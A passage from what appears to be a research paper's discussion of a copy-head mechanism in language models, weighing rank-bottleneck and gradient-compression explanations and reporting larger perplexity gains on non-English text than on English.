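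This result ties the gain to the size of the vocabulary, but it can't distinguish between the two explanations, because the limit on rank and the compression of the gradient both disappear once d exceeds V. Using bytes also removes rare tokens. In a vocabulary of 49,152, many rows of W get few useful updates, and copying a rare name doesn't depend on its row, while all common bytes get plenty of training. The byte models also had less to copy from, since 2,048 bytes correspond to only about 500 tokens. The result conflicts with the character-level gain of TRIME on Enwik8, where no bottleneck existed either. The TRIME model was trained on far less text, which may have left it worse at copying through self-attention.

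The context partition poses a problem for both explanations. It lifts the rank limit but gained little when trained from scratch, so a higher rank is not enough. The vector that scores context words is multiplied only by those words' rows of W, a few hundred or thousand at most. By the argument about the number of rows, errors on context words should therefore reach that vector with little compression, as they reach the copy head's query. If this mattered most, the partition should have done better. It lacks a way to tell one position from another and a separate decision about whether to copy.

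The largest gains came on text unlike the training data. The 135-million-parameter models had trained only on English. On English web text, the copy head lowered the perplexity of the full-attention model by about 2%, but on French, German, Italian, Mandarin Chinese and Arabic it did so by 14 to 22%. Copying names and phrases from the context requires no knowledge of the language, and it helps more when the model can predict less from its training. A cleaner signal for learning English would not readily explain why the improvement was so much larger on Chinese.
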